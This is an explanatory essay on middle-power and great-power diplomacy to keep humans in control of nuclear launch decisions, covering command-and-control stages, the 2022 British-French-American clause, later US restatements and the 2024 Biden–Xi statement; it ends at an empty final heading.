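# Middle-power diplomacy to keep humans in control of nuclear launch decisions

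## Nuclear launch decisions, human control, and the states involved

Nine states have nuclear weapons, and in each of them a small number of people can order their use. Since 2022 several of these states have promised that people will keep that role as their armed forces adopt artificial intelligence (AI). Britain, France and the United States wrote the first joint promise. Mexico, the Netherlands, South Korea and other states without nuclear weapons have since tried to widen it at summits on military AI, at the United Nations and at conferences on nuclear treaties.

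The promises concern nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), meaning the people, procedures and equipment that detect an attack, advise the leader, and authorize and carry out a launch. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) estimates that the United States alone has about 250 separate NC3 systems on the ground, in the air and in space. "Human control" in the diplomatic texts means that people make, or can overrule, the choices leading to nuclear use. The texts differ on which of the many choices involved in a launch this covers.

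### A launch decision, step by step

The American procedure is the best documented. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who spent much of his career studying such procedures, described it minute by minute in *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (2019), using the example of a Russian missile headed for the United States. The missile would take about half an hour to arrive, but one fired from a submarine near the coast might take half that.

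Within about a minute of a launch, infrared satellites detect the missile's hot exhaust and relay the data to several warning centres at once. Both Cold War powers partly automated early warning to give officials more time to think about retaliation, according to Alice Saltini's *AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (2023), a study for the European Leadership Network, a think tank. Newer AI could combine many more sensor feeds, tell one type of attack from another, or find launch preparations in satellite images. It could also mistake a natural phenomenon for a missile. China seems to be building a warning system like the American and Russian ones. In *World nuclear forces*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Kristensen and Korda (2026) cite a US Defense Department report that Chinese satellites can detect a missile within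 90 seconds and alert a command centre within three or four minutes.

Duty teams at two American headquarters then assess the signal. By the fourth minute they must report no, medium or high confidence that the threat is real. The American system draws on two independent sources that work on different physical principles, such as infrared satellites and radar. But ground radars detect the missile only in mid-flight, around minutes ten to fifteen. In Blair's timeline the president joins the call before then, so the discussion begins with satellite data alone.

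AI could resolve conflicting signals faster than a human team, but it could also fail where a team would not. In November 1979 a training tape somehow ended up in a working American warning computer and set off a false alarm. The 2025 essay *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* argues that an AI working from sensor data would almost certainly have reported a real attack, because a realistic training tape contains the same data. Catching the error took someone who could look outside the data. Saltini points out that there are hardly any real nuclear crises to train a model on, so developers would have to rely on synthetic ones.

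If confidence is medium or high, officers notify the president and call in whichever advisers they can reach. The head of Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, then presents the options and their expected death tolls. Blair told BloombergQuint's *Trump and the Nuclear Football* (2017) that this briefing might last no longer than half a minute. The options come from prepared plans, reportedly in a book inside the "football", the case that a military aide keeps near the president. The president can ask for something else only if time permits, so software that helped to write those plans months earlier would greatly affect what the president could choose. Decision-support systems could also propose responses during the crisis. Saltini found official or expert interest in such systems in all five states she studied: the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France.

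The US president alone decides whether to launch, and neither the military nor Congress can overrule the order, according to a second Congressional Research Service briefing. Some analysts estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to decide; Blair estimated six at most. These figures assume that the president wants to launch before the incoming warheads land. Missiles on submarines might well survive an attack, so the president could also wait. Much of the time pressure therefore comes from a choice of strategy, and faster software is only one way to relieve it.

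The Pentagon's war room next checks the president's identity against codes on a card the president carries, then drafts and sends the launch order. The order, which Blair put at half the length of a tweet, contains the chosen option, the launch time, and the codes that unlock the weapons and prove the order is genuine. AI could speed up delivery, find working communication routes, and defend the network against hackers. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, who write on military AI, told War on the Rocks (2026) that the Pentagon already uses AI in the cybersecurity of nuclear command, though nuclear operations as a whole are "taking a back seat" to its other AI projects. Saltini also found Russian experts discussing semi-automatic transmission of launch orders.

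Finally the crews check the codes, assign targets, unlock the missiles and fire. This takes two to seven minutes for land-based missiles and 15 to 20 for submarines, according to an article in War on the Rocks. On a submarine, two senior officers must first take the firing key out of a safe. Computers have long handled targeting and guidance, but the crews remain a barrier to a launch that nobody ordered. In Blair's scenario, the first American missiles leave their silos at about minute 22, about five minutes before the Russian warheads begin to explode.

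Nobody outside the governments involved knows exactly how much AI these systems contain. Kristensen and Korda say that AI now clearly contributes to many of them, and that it is commonly assumed to do so mainly in maintenance, training simulators and routine monitoring.

### In, on and out of the loop

Military writers describe the human role in relation to a "loop", the cycle in which a system senses, decides and acts. With a human in the loop, the system cannot act until a person authorizes it. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, the system acts and nobody can intervene. The US Defense Department defined the terms in 2012 for weapons that select targets, not for nuclear command. According to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, the nuclear-armed states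 have not agreed on definitions of their own.

The vocabulary suits a single weapon better than a chain of six stages, because the degree of human control can change from one stage to the next. A warning network might send alerts automatically while officers watch, yet a launch might still require the president's order.

*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* gives an example of how little a leader's final say can amount to. In it, AI handles everything from the satellite and radar data to a high-confidence recommendation, which goes to the national leader. The leader is in the loop, since no missile launches without an order, but knows only what the software has reported about the attack and has perhaps six minutes to question it. No analyst can help, because none has looked at the raw data.

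Automation bias, the tendency to defer to a computer's conclusions, makes this worse. Saltini's project ran two tabletop exercises with experts from the five states, and the younger participants in particular were inclined to trust the AI's output. Many others went back to traditional warning systems, and leaders in the games seemed readier to accept advice that matched what they already believed. The participants were experts in a workshop with nothing at stake, so the results are weak evidence of how a president would behave. The exercises do suggest that a leader may either accept bad advice or pick out the advice that suits them.

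Chris McGuire, a former State Department specialist on nuclear arms control, argued on ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that AI will greatly improve early warning and detection, and that only the decision to use the weapons has to stay with the president. Saltini proposed that the five states hold off on using the riskiest types of model, such as large language models, whose reasoning nobody can yet trace reliably. Both would keep the launch decision with people, but they disagree about whether protecting that decision alone is enough.

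### Perimeter and the alarm of 1983

The Soviet Union built the best-known system for automatic retaliation, Perimeter, which entered service in the mid-1980s and which Western writers usually call the Dead Hand. It was a response to an old fear that a surprise strike would kill the leadership before anyone could order retaliation. American presidents had dealt with this risk by giving some generals and admirals conditional authority to launch, a practice called predelegation. Soviet leaders, used to strict central control, would not do that. According to Blair (2014), they dug deep command bunkers and built an apparatus that "automated retaliation".

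Valery Yarynich, a Soviet colonel who had worked on the system, gave a more qualified account after the Cold War. He said the high command first had to switch Perimeter on during a crisis. The system then monitored automatically whether sensors registered nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and whether the links to the General Staff still worked. If there had been explosions and the links were dead, launch authority passed to a few officers in a protected bunker. They could then fire command rockets, which would fly across the country and radio launch orders directly to the missiles, without any action by the missile crews.

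Perimeter automated the assessment, the transfer of authority and the final transmission, but left people to switch the system on and fire the command rockets. Blair's phrase fits the automated steps better than the human ones. In effect, the Soviet leaders had accepted a form of predelegation after all, with a machine to test whether the condition had been met. The officers would have been in the loop by any definition, but cut off from everyone above them, with little to go on besides the system's own report that their country was under nuclear attack. Outsiders have never been able to examine Perimeter, and this account rests largely on what a few insiders chose to tell.

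Stanislav Petrov's case concerns a much earlier stage. On the night of 26 September 1983, he was the duty officer at a bunker south of Moscow that monitored new Soviet warning satellites. The computer reported one missile launch from the United States, then four more, and rated the warning as highly reliable. Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm. He later said he expected a real attack to involve hundreds of missiles, did not trust the new system, and knew that ground radar showed nothing. He also admitted he had not been sure. Investigators traced the fault to sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

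Petrov may deserve less credit for preventing a nuclear war than popular accounts often give him, because his superiors would also have looked for confirmation from radar. He had no authority to launch anything. His job was to judge a signal and pass it to his superiors, and he used his own idea of how a war would start, which the satellites could not supply. A rule that reserved only the final launch decision for people would have allowed a computer to replace him.

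Human assessment has drawbacks too. In January 1995, Russian radar crews tracked an unidentified rocket that turned out to be a Norwegian scientific rocket. According to Blair (1997), senior officers took about eight minutes to conclude that it was heading out to sea, only a few minutes before the deadline for responding to an attack. Software that recognized the rocket sooner would have reduced the danger.

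### The nine nuclear-armed states and the middle powers

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, recognizes five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France. It bars its other members from acquiring nuclear weapons and obliges all members to pursue disarmament. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. The table gives Kristensen and Korda's estimates for January 2026. Deployed warheads are on missiles or at bases with operational forces. The stockpile also includes warheads in storage, and the total also includes retired warheads awaiting dismantling.

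| State | Status under the NPT | Deployed | Stockpile | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Nuclear-weapon state | 1,796 | 4,400 | 5,420 |
| United States | Nuclear-weapon state | 1,770 | 3,700 | 5,042 |
| China | Nuclear-weapon state | 34 | 620 | 620 |
| France | Nuclear-weapon state | 280 | 290 | 370 |
| Britain | Nuclear-weapon state | 120 | 225 | 225 |
| India | Never joined | 12 | 190 | 190 |
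| Pakistan | Never joined | 0 | 170 | 170 |
| Israel | Never joined | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| North Korea | Announced withdrawal | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| World | | 4,012 | 9,745 | 12,187 |

The figures are uncertain. Kristensen and Korda are unsure of the Chinese and Indian deployments, and *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) lists no deployed Indian warheads. Britain stopped publishing its numbers in 2021. France did the same in March 2026, when President Macron also ordered an increase in the arsenal, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026).

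The smaller nuclear states (Britain, France, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea) together hold roughly a tenth of the world's usable warheads. Kristensen and Korda count 2,100 to 2,200 warheads on high alert, meaning they could be launched within minutes. Nearly all of these are American or Russian, and a small number are French or British.

"Middle power" has no fixed definition, but diplomats use it for a state that carries weight in negotiations without being one of the largest powers. Britain and France are middle powers with nuclear weapons, so their promises of human control are about their own conduct. Mexico, Austria, South Korea and the Netherlands have no nuclear weapons and can only press other states to make such promises and keep them. Mexico and Austria belong to the 2017 treaty that bans nuclear weapons, while South Korea relies on American nuclear protection and the Netherlands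 hosts American nuclear bombs.

### How far a promise binds

Governments have made promises on human control in documents of very different force. A working paper records the position of the one or more delegations that submit it to a conference, and nobody else has to accept it. A joint statement by two or more governments is usually a political commitment, a public promise that creates no legal duty and that a later government can drop. Pranay Vaddi, who handled arms control in the Biden White House, said on ChinaTalk that he "wouldn't call it an agreement" when the American and Chinese presidents endorsed human control in 2024, although he still counted it as a success. A United Nations General Assembly resolution has a wider reach, because every member state has a vote and none has a veto. On matters like this it is a recommendation, and a state that votes against it can give its reasons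 in an explanation of vote and carry on as before. Only a treaty is legally binding, and only on the states that ratify it. A treaty can also provide for inspections and exchanges of data, though it may expire or lose members. New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear forces and required both countries to declare them, expired in February 2026 with nothing to replace it. No treaty has ever covered AI in nuclear command.

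## The British, French and American commitment of 2022

Britain, France and the United States made the first joint promise of human control in a single clause of a working paper, the least binding of these documents. They submitted the paper to the NPT's review conference in the summer of 2022. Diplomats have since copied the clause into summit texts, and American officials have adapted it for their own policy, so its exact wording still matters.

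### How the promise arose

The idea had appeared in Washington more than a year earlier. In early 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a panel created by the US Congress, recommended that key states affirm as their policy that "only human beings can authorize employment of nuclear weapons". According to the Arms Control Association, the commission also wanted the United States to hold separate talks with Russia and China on how AI affects stability in a crisis. The proposed wording covers only authorization, so a state could keep that promise and still hand early warning, planning and the transmission of orders to machines.

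In its Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy of 15 June 2022, the UK government promised to maintain "human political control of our nuclear weapons" at all times, "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems", and strongly encouraged the other nuclear states to make similar commitments. "Political" points to the elected leadership, in practice the prime minister. The second phrase leaves room for Britain to use AI in its nuclear systems without saying whether it does.

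The rest of the strategy helps explain why Britain published this promise. British officials wanted other countries to declare their approach to military AI as well, because public declarations help with "understanding, scrutiny and dialogue". They expected that in a crisis it might be crucial to know whether a system was using AI, and how much. They proposed codes of conduct and other confidence-building measures, which they planned to discuss with potential adversaries as well as allies. They also intended to get as much military advantage from AI as they could.

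The joint paper by France, the United Kingdom and the United States, *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), followed six weeks later. It is dated 29 July, three days before the conference opened in New York. The published texts do not show which government drafted the clause on human control. The American Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022 shares most of the clause's wording, which might mean the draft was American, but the review came out after the joint paper and its wording could have come from there. Britain was the first of the three to publish a promise that mentioned AI and to ask others to match it. The Arms Control Association's list of national statements contains nothing from France before the joint paper. Julia Berghofer of the European Leadership Network writes in *Guarding the unthinkable* (2025) that the three decided together to take a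 lead on "responsible behaviour" within the NPT. Most likely the idea was American and Britain pushed for it, but the evidence for this is little more than the order of publication.

### The clause, phrase by phrase

In paragraph 5(vii), the three governments promise to "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" their "sovereign decisions" about using nuclear weapons. They describe this as "consistent with long-standing policy".

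If the policy is old, as that last phrase implies, no government has to change a system, cancel a project or write a new rule to comply. The paper does not identify the policy, so outsiders cannot compare it with current practice. Still, the governments wrote that they "will maintain" human control, so a later decision to automate a critical step would breach the commitment, at least in principle.

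The paper does not define either term in "human control and involvement." Control implies that a person can determine what happens, or at least stop it. Involvement is weaker and could mean playing any part, however small. The "and" suggests that both must be present.

The UK government has since explained what it means by human involvement in AI weapons generally, though not in nuclear command. Its *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee* (2024) describes involvement as happening at many points in a system's life, whenever qualified and authorized people use their judgement to "influence, direct or limit" what the system does. On this view, an engineer who sets a threshold during testing is involved, even though the work takes place far from the battlefield and years before the system is used. The response also says that the right amount of autonomy depends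 on the setting, and that a high-speed air defence system might warrant more of it than fighting in a city. This account does not necessarily apply to the nuclear clause, where the stakes and pace are different, but it shows that a signatory can use the word "involvement" without meaning that a person approves each step.

The same response suggests why governments keep such terms vague. The Lords committee had asked for official definitions of fully and partially autonomous weapons. The government refused, partly because campaigners for a treaty would use any official definition as a starting point for a ban. Nuclear planners have at least as much reason to avoid a definition that someone could later hold them to.

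The most ambitious phrase is "all actions critical to informing and executing". "Executing" covers the steps after the leader has decided, such as verifying and transmitting the order and firing the missiles. "Informing" covers the steps before, including detecting an attack, judging whether the signal is real, and briefing the leader. This is much broader than the American commission's sentence and covers work like Petrov's in 1983.

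The word "critical" narrows the commitment, because each state decides for itself which actions are critical. Assessing a warning surely qualifies. It is less clear whether using software to sort satellite images days before a crisis does, or using it to help write the strike options months before, although either could shape what a leader sees and can choose. The clause also does not forbid AI at any stage. A state could use a model to rate the likelihood of an attack and comply by having an officer confirm the rating, even if the officer had no independent way to check it.

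Read literally, the clause covers actions that inform and execute decisions, but not the decision itself, which it assumes a person makes. "Sovereign" means only that the decision belongs to the state itself, not to an ally or an international body. That would have mattered to Britain and France. British officials describe their weapons as "operationally independent" and argue that NATO is safer with three separate centres of nuclear decision-making, because an adversary has to take each of them into account.

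But the clause does not restrict predelegation, because a government that had authorised generals to launch if the capital were destroyed could call their decision sovereign too. The British phrase of June, "human political control", is harder to reconcile with predelegation.

The clause is also limited to "employment", meaning use. It does not cover putting bombers on alert or sending missile launchers out of their garrisons, though an adversary may react to either as if it were the first step toward use. The clause does not clearly cover a conventional attack on another country's nuclear forces either.

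The paper never mentions AI, so the clause applies equally to a neural network and to a 1980s machine like Perimeter. But the three governments accepted no duty specific to AI, such as testing models in a certain way or keeping some types out of the warning system. They did not have to disclose whether they use AI. Others treated the clause as a promise about AI because of its context, above all the British strategy.

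### A standard for all, or a contrast with Moscow

The clause is the seventh of nine items in a list of measures to reduce the risk of nuclear war. Two other items also bear on human control. In the fifth, the three governments say that they continue to put in place procedures that give leaders "sufficient time to gather information and consider courses of action" in a crisis. Without enough time, leaders would have only nominal control over the decision. The paper sets no minimum, however, and the same commitment covers three governments in very different positions. British submarines on patrol are at several days' notice to fire, according to the UK government's *Draft national report pursuant to actions 20 and 21* (2025). An American president who wanted to launch before Russian warheads landed would have about six minutes to decide.

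In the sixth item, the three states say they keep their weapons under "persistent positive control" to prevent accidents and unauthorized detonations. This deals with faulty weapons and disobedient officers, not with bad advice to a leader. There is little evidence about how governments test such safeguards. Berghofer found that the United States is the only one of the nine nuclear-armed states known to have comprehensively reviewed its protections against unauthorized, accidental or mistaken use. Congress ordered two such reviews. After the first, in 1990–92, the US Navy added coded control devices to its submarine missiles. The Biden administration finished the second shortly before it left office, and by October 2025 the Trump administration had said nothing publicly about the findings. France sets out its safeguards in its Defence Code, while Britain has no single document that does so.

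In the working paper's opening paragraph, the three governments reaffirm the January 2022 statement in which the leaders of all five nuclear-weapon states agreed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. They then condemn Russia's "unprovoked and unlawful war of aggression against Ukraine" and its "reckless nuclear actions", and call on Moscow to return to the principles it had signed. The *Joint ministerial statement by the UK, US and France* (2022), issued by the foreign ministries on 1 August, repeats the criticism and presents the working paper as a way of putting the January statement into practice.

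The paper can be read as a standard for every nuclear-weapon state or as a comparison that shows Russia in a bad light. Its title refers to nuclear-weapon states in general, which suggests a standard. Britain, France and the United States also introduced their list as elements of risk reduction that the whole conference "could endorse", and Britain had asked other nuclear states to make the same kind of promise only weeks before. The absence of two of the five nuclear-weapon states supports the second reading, since all five had agreed on a text in January. So does the paragraph in which the three called themselves "responsible custodians" and accused Russia of recklessness. Russia could hardly have endorsed the paper without accepting the accusation.

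After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, no Western government would have issued a joint text with Moscow as though nothing had happened. Britain, France and the United States probably wanted their list of good practices both to keep the subject under discussion and to draw a contrast with Russia. But the list also associated the promise of human control with one side of a dispute, which made the promise harder to extend to other states.

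The 2022 review conference did not endorse the commitment. Wilfred Wan's SIPRI yearbook chapter, *The 10th review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty*, recounts that many states without nuclear weapons already suspected that talk of risk reduction was a distraction from disarmament. The draft final document would still have committed the five nuclear-weapon states to regular dialogue about their doctrines, better arrangements for managing crises, and the lowest possible alert levels. Wan does not list human control among these measures, so the conference would probably not have endorsed the commitment even if it had adopted the draft. On the last day, Russia objected to passages on Ukraine's nuclear facilities and on the security assurances Ukraine had received in 1994. No other state was prepared to block the text, but the conference worked by consensus and ended without an agreed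 document.

### The American versions

The United States has since restated the promise several times, with different wording each time. In the Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022, the Biden administration undertook to keep "a human 'in the loop'" for all actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions to "initiate and terminate" the use of nuclear weapons. The review covers the same stages as the joint paper but replaces "control and involvement" with "in the loop", which is stricter under the Pentagon's own definition. It also refers to the president, where the joint paper refers only to "sovereign decisions", and extends the promise to decisions to stop using nuclear weapons. This extension matters because humans would also lose control if a machine kept a nuclear war going after the president wanted to end it.

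American officials then tried to bring in the other two nuclear-weapon states. On 2 May 2024 Paul Dean, a senior arms-control official at the State Department, told reporters that the United States, Britain and France had all committed to human control over nuclear weapons, and that Washington would welcome a similar statement from China and Russia. He also suggested that the five could take it up together. Dean's appeal repeated Britain's of 2022, but it named the two governments and left out the working paper's condemnation of Moscow. Six months later China and the United States agreed on a sentence about human control, but they did so at a meeting between their presidents, and the sentence was narrower than the 2022 clause.

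Congress added its own version in section 1638 of the defence authorization act for fiscal 2025, which became law in December 2024. Under the section, US policy is that AI should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions" in carrying out the president's decisions on the use of nuclear weapons. A human on the loop who could stop an automatic launch would not be enough, because failing to stop a launch is not a positive action. The requirement covers the execution of decisions but not the information behind them. Encode's *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* describes the section as allowing AI in early warning and strategic communications while people keep the critical decisions.

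Encode, a campaign group, helped write the provision and lobbied for it, so its praise is predictable, but its account of the intention is more useful. The congressional supporters it names, Senator Ed Markey and Representatives Ted Lieu and Sara Jacobs, are all Democrats, although the bill passed with votes from both parties. Unlike a posture review, the section is law and will remain in force when presidents change. However, it is a statement of policy worded as "should not", which is much weaker than a prohibition.

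At the end of 2024 the United States had two standards, because the posture review covered the information that reaches the president and the statute's sentence on human action did not.

### Among the five

Dean's suggestion pointed towards the P5 process, a series of meetings among the five nuclear-weapon states that Britain set up in 2009. It was the obvious place to seek a common promise, but reaching one there would be difficult because the five meet to consult rather than negotiate, and they act only by consensus. British officials wrote in their 2025 draft report that they had attended several meetings since the invasion of Ukraine, the latest in December 2024, and that Russia's conduct had limited what the meetings could achieve.

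Sahil Shah wrote in the European Leadership Network's *P5 perspectives on the 2026 NPT Review Conference* (2026), shortly before that conference opened with Britain in the chair, that the P5 process's Western members had refused to do business as usual with Russia. Britain had also been wary of widening the agenda or sending more senior people. Talks on reducing risk mostly covered what each side saw as dangerous, a subject on which the five were unlikely to agree. They had held no structured talks on AI, even though it was already entering military decision-support and intelligence work and could leave leaders with less time and less reason to trust the information they received. Another commentary in the series, on the United States, adds that China continued to treat its place in the P5 process as a substitute for direct security talks with Washington.

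Shah proposed that the five bring technologists into their delegations, perhaps form a working group, and set common minimum standards, including for "meaningful human control over relevant systems". Nearly four years after the joint paper, then, Shah, a sympathetic observer, still thought that the five lacked a shared standard. SIPRI researchers had similarly found in *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) that human control had become a prominent subject among states with and without nuclear weapons, but that national positions remained unclear.

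The three countries' 2022 offer to help build secure communication channels among the five capitals had fared no better. Shah reported that the channels remained uneven and underused and that none linked all five, although the American and Russian risk reduction centres had never lost contact with each other.

At the close of the May 2026 conference, France reported that the five had committed to a substantive dialogue on building confidence and reducing strategic risks. France took over the chair that summer. French diplomats had said their priorities would be to reduce strategic risks, halt the production of material for nuclear weapons, bring the nuclear test ban into force, hold talks on strategic stability, and produce fuller national reports. They did not mention human control of AI, though it could fit under the first priority. They insisted that any stability talks take account of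 how much smaller the French and British arsenals are than those of the other nuclear-weapon states.

### The national reports of 2026

Each of the three countries also prepared a national report for the 2026 conference, in which it could renew, change or drop the promise. The Trump administration kept the promise, although it had abandoned much of its predecessor's arms-control policy. In the passage that the Arms Control Association quotes, the administration promised to "retain – in all cases – a human 'in the loop'", both while the president is being informed and while others carry out an order to start or end nuclear use. American delegates also held a voluntary side event to discuss the report with other delegations.

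The new text added the phrase "in all cases", which on its face rules out an exception for emergencies, such as an automatic response after the leadership has been killed. But it dropped the words "all actions critical to". The 2022 text required a human in the loop for every critical action, while a human somewhere in the process of informing the president could satisfy the new one. Nothing suggests that officials intended a loophole, and they may have wanted a shorter sentence. A Republican administration had still kept a Democratic one's promise that human control would cover the information given to the president as well as the president's order.

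France's report only refers back to the August 2022 commitment, in a section on control over nuclear weapons and the decision to use them. This at least confirms that France still regards the joint wording as its own policy.

Britain's position is harder to determine from its reporting. The draft of March 2025 states that only the prime minister can authorize the use of British nuclear weapons, which "ensures that political control is always maintained". This wording resembles the promise of June 2022 but omits the word "human". The draft's sections on doctrine and risk reduction do not mention AI or repeat the joint clause, though officials had warned that some topics would be left for the final version.

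The British government published the *UK National Report for the 11th Review Conference* (2026) on 26 February. The responsible minister, Stephen Doughty, told Parliament that it showed Britain's commitment to its obligations under the treaty. When the Arms Control Association revised its list of promises in July 2026, it cited the new American and French reports but relied on texts from 2022 and 2024 for Britain.

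That need not mean London had become less committed to the idea. Conservative ministers made the original promise, and Labour, which took office in 2024, has kept it. In an answer about AI in nuclear systems, reported by the UK Defence Journal, the Labour defence minister Lord Coaker repeated the 2022 sentence almost word for word. He also said that research into the risks of AI in "sensitive applications" was under way, but named no project.

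## The Biden–Xi statement of 2024 and the Shenzhen declaration of 2026

In Lima on 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". It was the first time China and the United States had made such a statement together. Two years later Xi met Donald Trump and Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen, where the three issued a peace declaration that did not mention human control. Both meetings took place around the yearly summit of APEC, a forum of Pacific Rim economies. Britain and France, which had helped write the 2022 clause, do not belong to APEC and attended neither meeting.

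### The road to Lima

The Biden administration had wanted the statement a year earlier. Shortly before Biden and Xi met at Woodside, California, in November 2023, the South China Morning Post reported that they would pledge to keep AI out of the control of nuclear warheads. They made no such pledge and, according to the Lawfare analysis *Too Much Too Soon*, did not even set up formal discussions on the subject. Biden's aides said only that Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, would keep talking to Wang Yi, China's senior foreign policy official.

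The same analysis offers some reasons for China's caution. The United States had already made the promise unilaterally in 2022, so it had nothing to give up in exchange. Chinese officials may also have thought less of the idea because a rival had proposed it, a bias psychologists call reactive devaluation. Other governments had doubts too. In February 2023 the United States included the 2022 clause in a political declaration on military AI that it hoped many states would endorse. It had removed the clause by November, and Bonnie Jenkins, a senior State Department official, explained that it might have become a "stumbling block".

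China was even more reluctant to discuss its nuclear arsenal. The two governments held rare talks on arms control on 6 November 2023, and in January 2024 a White House official publicly urged Beijing to respond to American ideas for reducing risk (AFP, *China says halted nuclear arms talks with US over Taiwan weapons sales*, 2024). On 17 July 2024 the Chinese foreign ministry announced that it would hold off on another round because Washington kept selling arms to Taiwan (Liang, *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales*, 2024). In a Carnegie Endowment study published the same day, Zhao (2024) wrote that Chinese officials were saying increasingly clearly that the two countries should stabilize their political relationship before taking on nuclear issues.

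The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* traces some of this scepticism to history. American and Soviet negotiators achieved nothing of substance until the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. Within nine months of the crisis, they had agreed on a hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests. Chinese leaders have had no comparable experience. They also object that their arsenal is much smaller than the American and Russian ones.

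AI was an easier subject. At Woodside the presidents had agreed that government experts should meet to discuss its risks, and they met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The day before, Table.Media's *AI dialogue* (2024) reported that Washington was urging China to join a declaration on AI and nuclear weapons, as Paul Dean of the State Department had done publicly two weeks earlier. But Geneva was a poor place to settle the matter, because neither delegation's listed members came from a defence ministry. The American delegation came from the White House and the departments of State and Commerce, according to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024). The Chinese one came from the foreign ministry, civilian agencies for technology, industry, planning and the internet, and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office.

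During the Geneva talks, the Americans raised China's misuse of AI. The Chinese protested against American restrictions on their AI industry and argued that the United Nations should lead on global rules, according to the Chinese readout translated by the newsletter Geopolitechs. Neither government's summary mentions nuclear weapons, and Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*, drawing on Reuters, reported that the talks were not thought to have covered launch decisions. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, Sullivan (2026) conceded that the talks had produced no significant results, though he thought they had helped both sides identify risks that needed more work.

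Sullivan negotiated with his Chinese counterpart in parallel. He wrote that the sentence took more than a year to agree on, though in an interview for PBS's *Fmr. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on China* (2026) he said nearly a year. He gave two reasons for the delay: Chinese officials distrust American proposals for reducing risk, and an agreement with Washington would visibly separate Beijing from Moscow, which had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies. As late as September 2024, China declined to endorse the document from the Seoul summit on military AI, which repeated the 2022 clause. When a reporter in Lima asked how Beijing's position had changed since then, Sullivan referred the reporter to the Chinese. According to the transcript in the American Presidency Project's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), he said that the two sides had not had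 this agreement at Woodside but had it that day.

These accounts come from the American side, whose negotiators have an interest in stressing how hard the work was. But the failure at Woodside and the refusal in Seoul were both public, and they support Sullivan's claim that China was reluctant.

### The readouts side by side

The presidents signed nothing in Lima. The White House published one summary of the meeting, and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published two. The table compares the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) with the main Chinese readout, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), and with *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), which a ministry spokesperson issued about three and a half hours later.

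| Subject | White House | China, main readout | China, spokesperson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Leaders "affirmed" the need | Leaders "stressed" the need | Leaders "affirmed" the need |
| Risks of AI systems | Address them and improve safety | Absent | Deal with them and make AI safer |
| Military AI | Consider the risks; develop it prudently and responsibly | Absent | Consider the risks; develop it prudently and responsibly |
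| International cooperation and AI for good | Present | Present | Present |

The sentence on nuclear weapons is the same in all three except for the verb, so the negotiators had evidently agreed on its wording. China's main readout omits the passages on AI risks and military AI, perhaps only for brevity, since most of it covers Xi's views on the relationship and on Taiwan. Chinese officials still included the nuclear sentence, so they were not trying to hide it.

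The sentence appears in the passage on AI in all three summaries, but it does not mention AI. In it the leaders affirmed a need, but neither government committed to do anything. Sullivan later went further than anything the governments published in Lima, describing on PBS an agreement that the two countries would "ensure" that nobody ever handed the decision to an AI.

### Why Beijing could accept it

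The 2022 clause also covered the steps before and after a decision on nuclear use. The Lima sentence covers only the decision, so China could automate the other steps without contradicting it. The gap matters because China is building an early-warning system and enlarging its arsenal. Pranay Vaddi, who worked on the issue in the Biden White House, told ChinaTalk that the joint statement was "much simpler, less expansive" than the American policy.

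The narrower wording is probably the main reason China agreed in Lima after declining in Seoul, but other things had also changed. The Seoul document contained much besides the nuclear clause, and China would have been one of dozens of states endorsing a text drafted largely by others. In Lima, Xi made a statement with one other president. He said there that one lesson of the previous four years was that the two countries should treat each other as equals.

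The sentence also avoided arms control. Sullivan told reporters that arms control concerns how many weapons a country has and where it deploys them, whereas nuclear risk reduction means practices that help avoid mistakes and miscalculation. China could endorse a risk-reduction principle while its arms-control talks with Washington remained suspended, and without revealing anything about its warheads or command system.

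The timing also mattered, because Trump had just won the American election and was threatening tariffs of 60 per cent. Shen Dingli, an international relations scholar in Shanghai, told reporters that China did not want relations to fall into turmoil before Trump took office. Xi named AI among the global challenges on which the two countries should cooperate, and a shared sentence on nuclear safety let him show some cooperation while conceding little.

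Biden gained a public Chinese commitment on a nuclear subject, which Washington had rarely been able to get. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, noted that the American readout largely repeated the previous year's, and called human control the one notable development. The United States conceded nothing, since its own policy already went further. But Biden had two months left in office, and Sullivan admitted he had no assurance that Trump would carry the agreement forward.

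### What the sentence was worth

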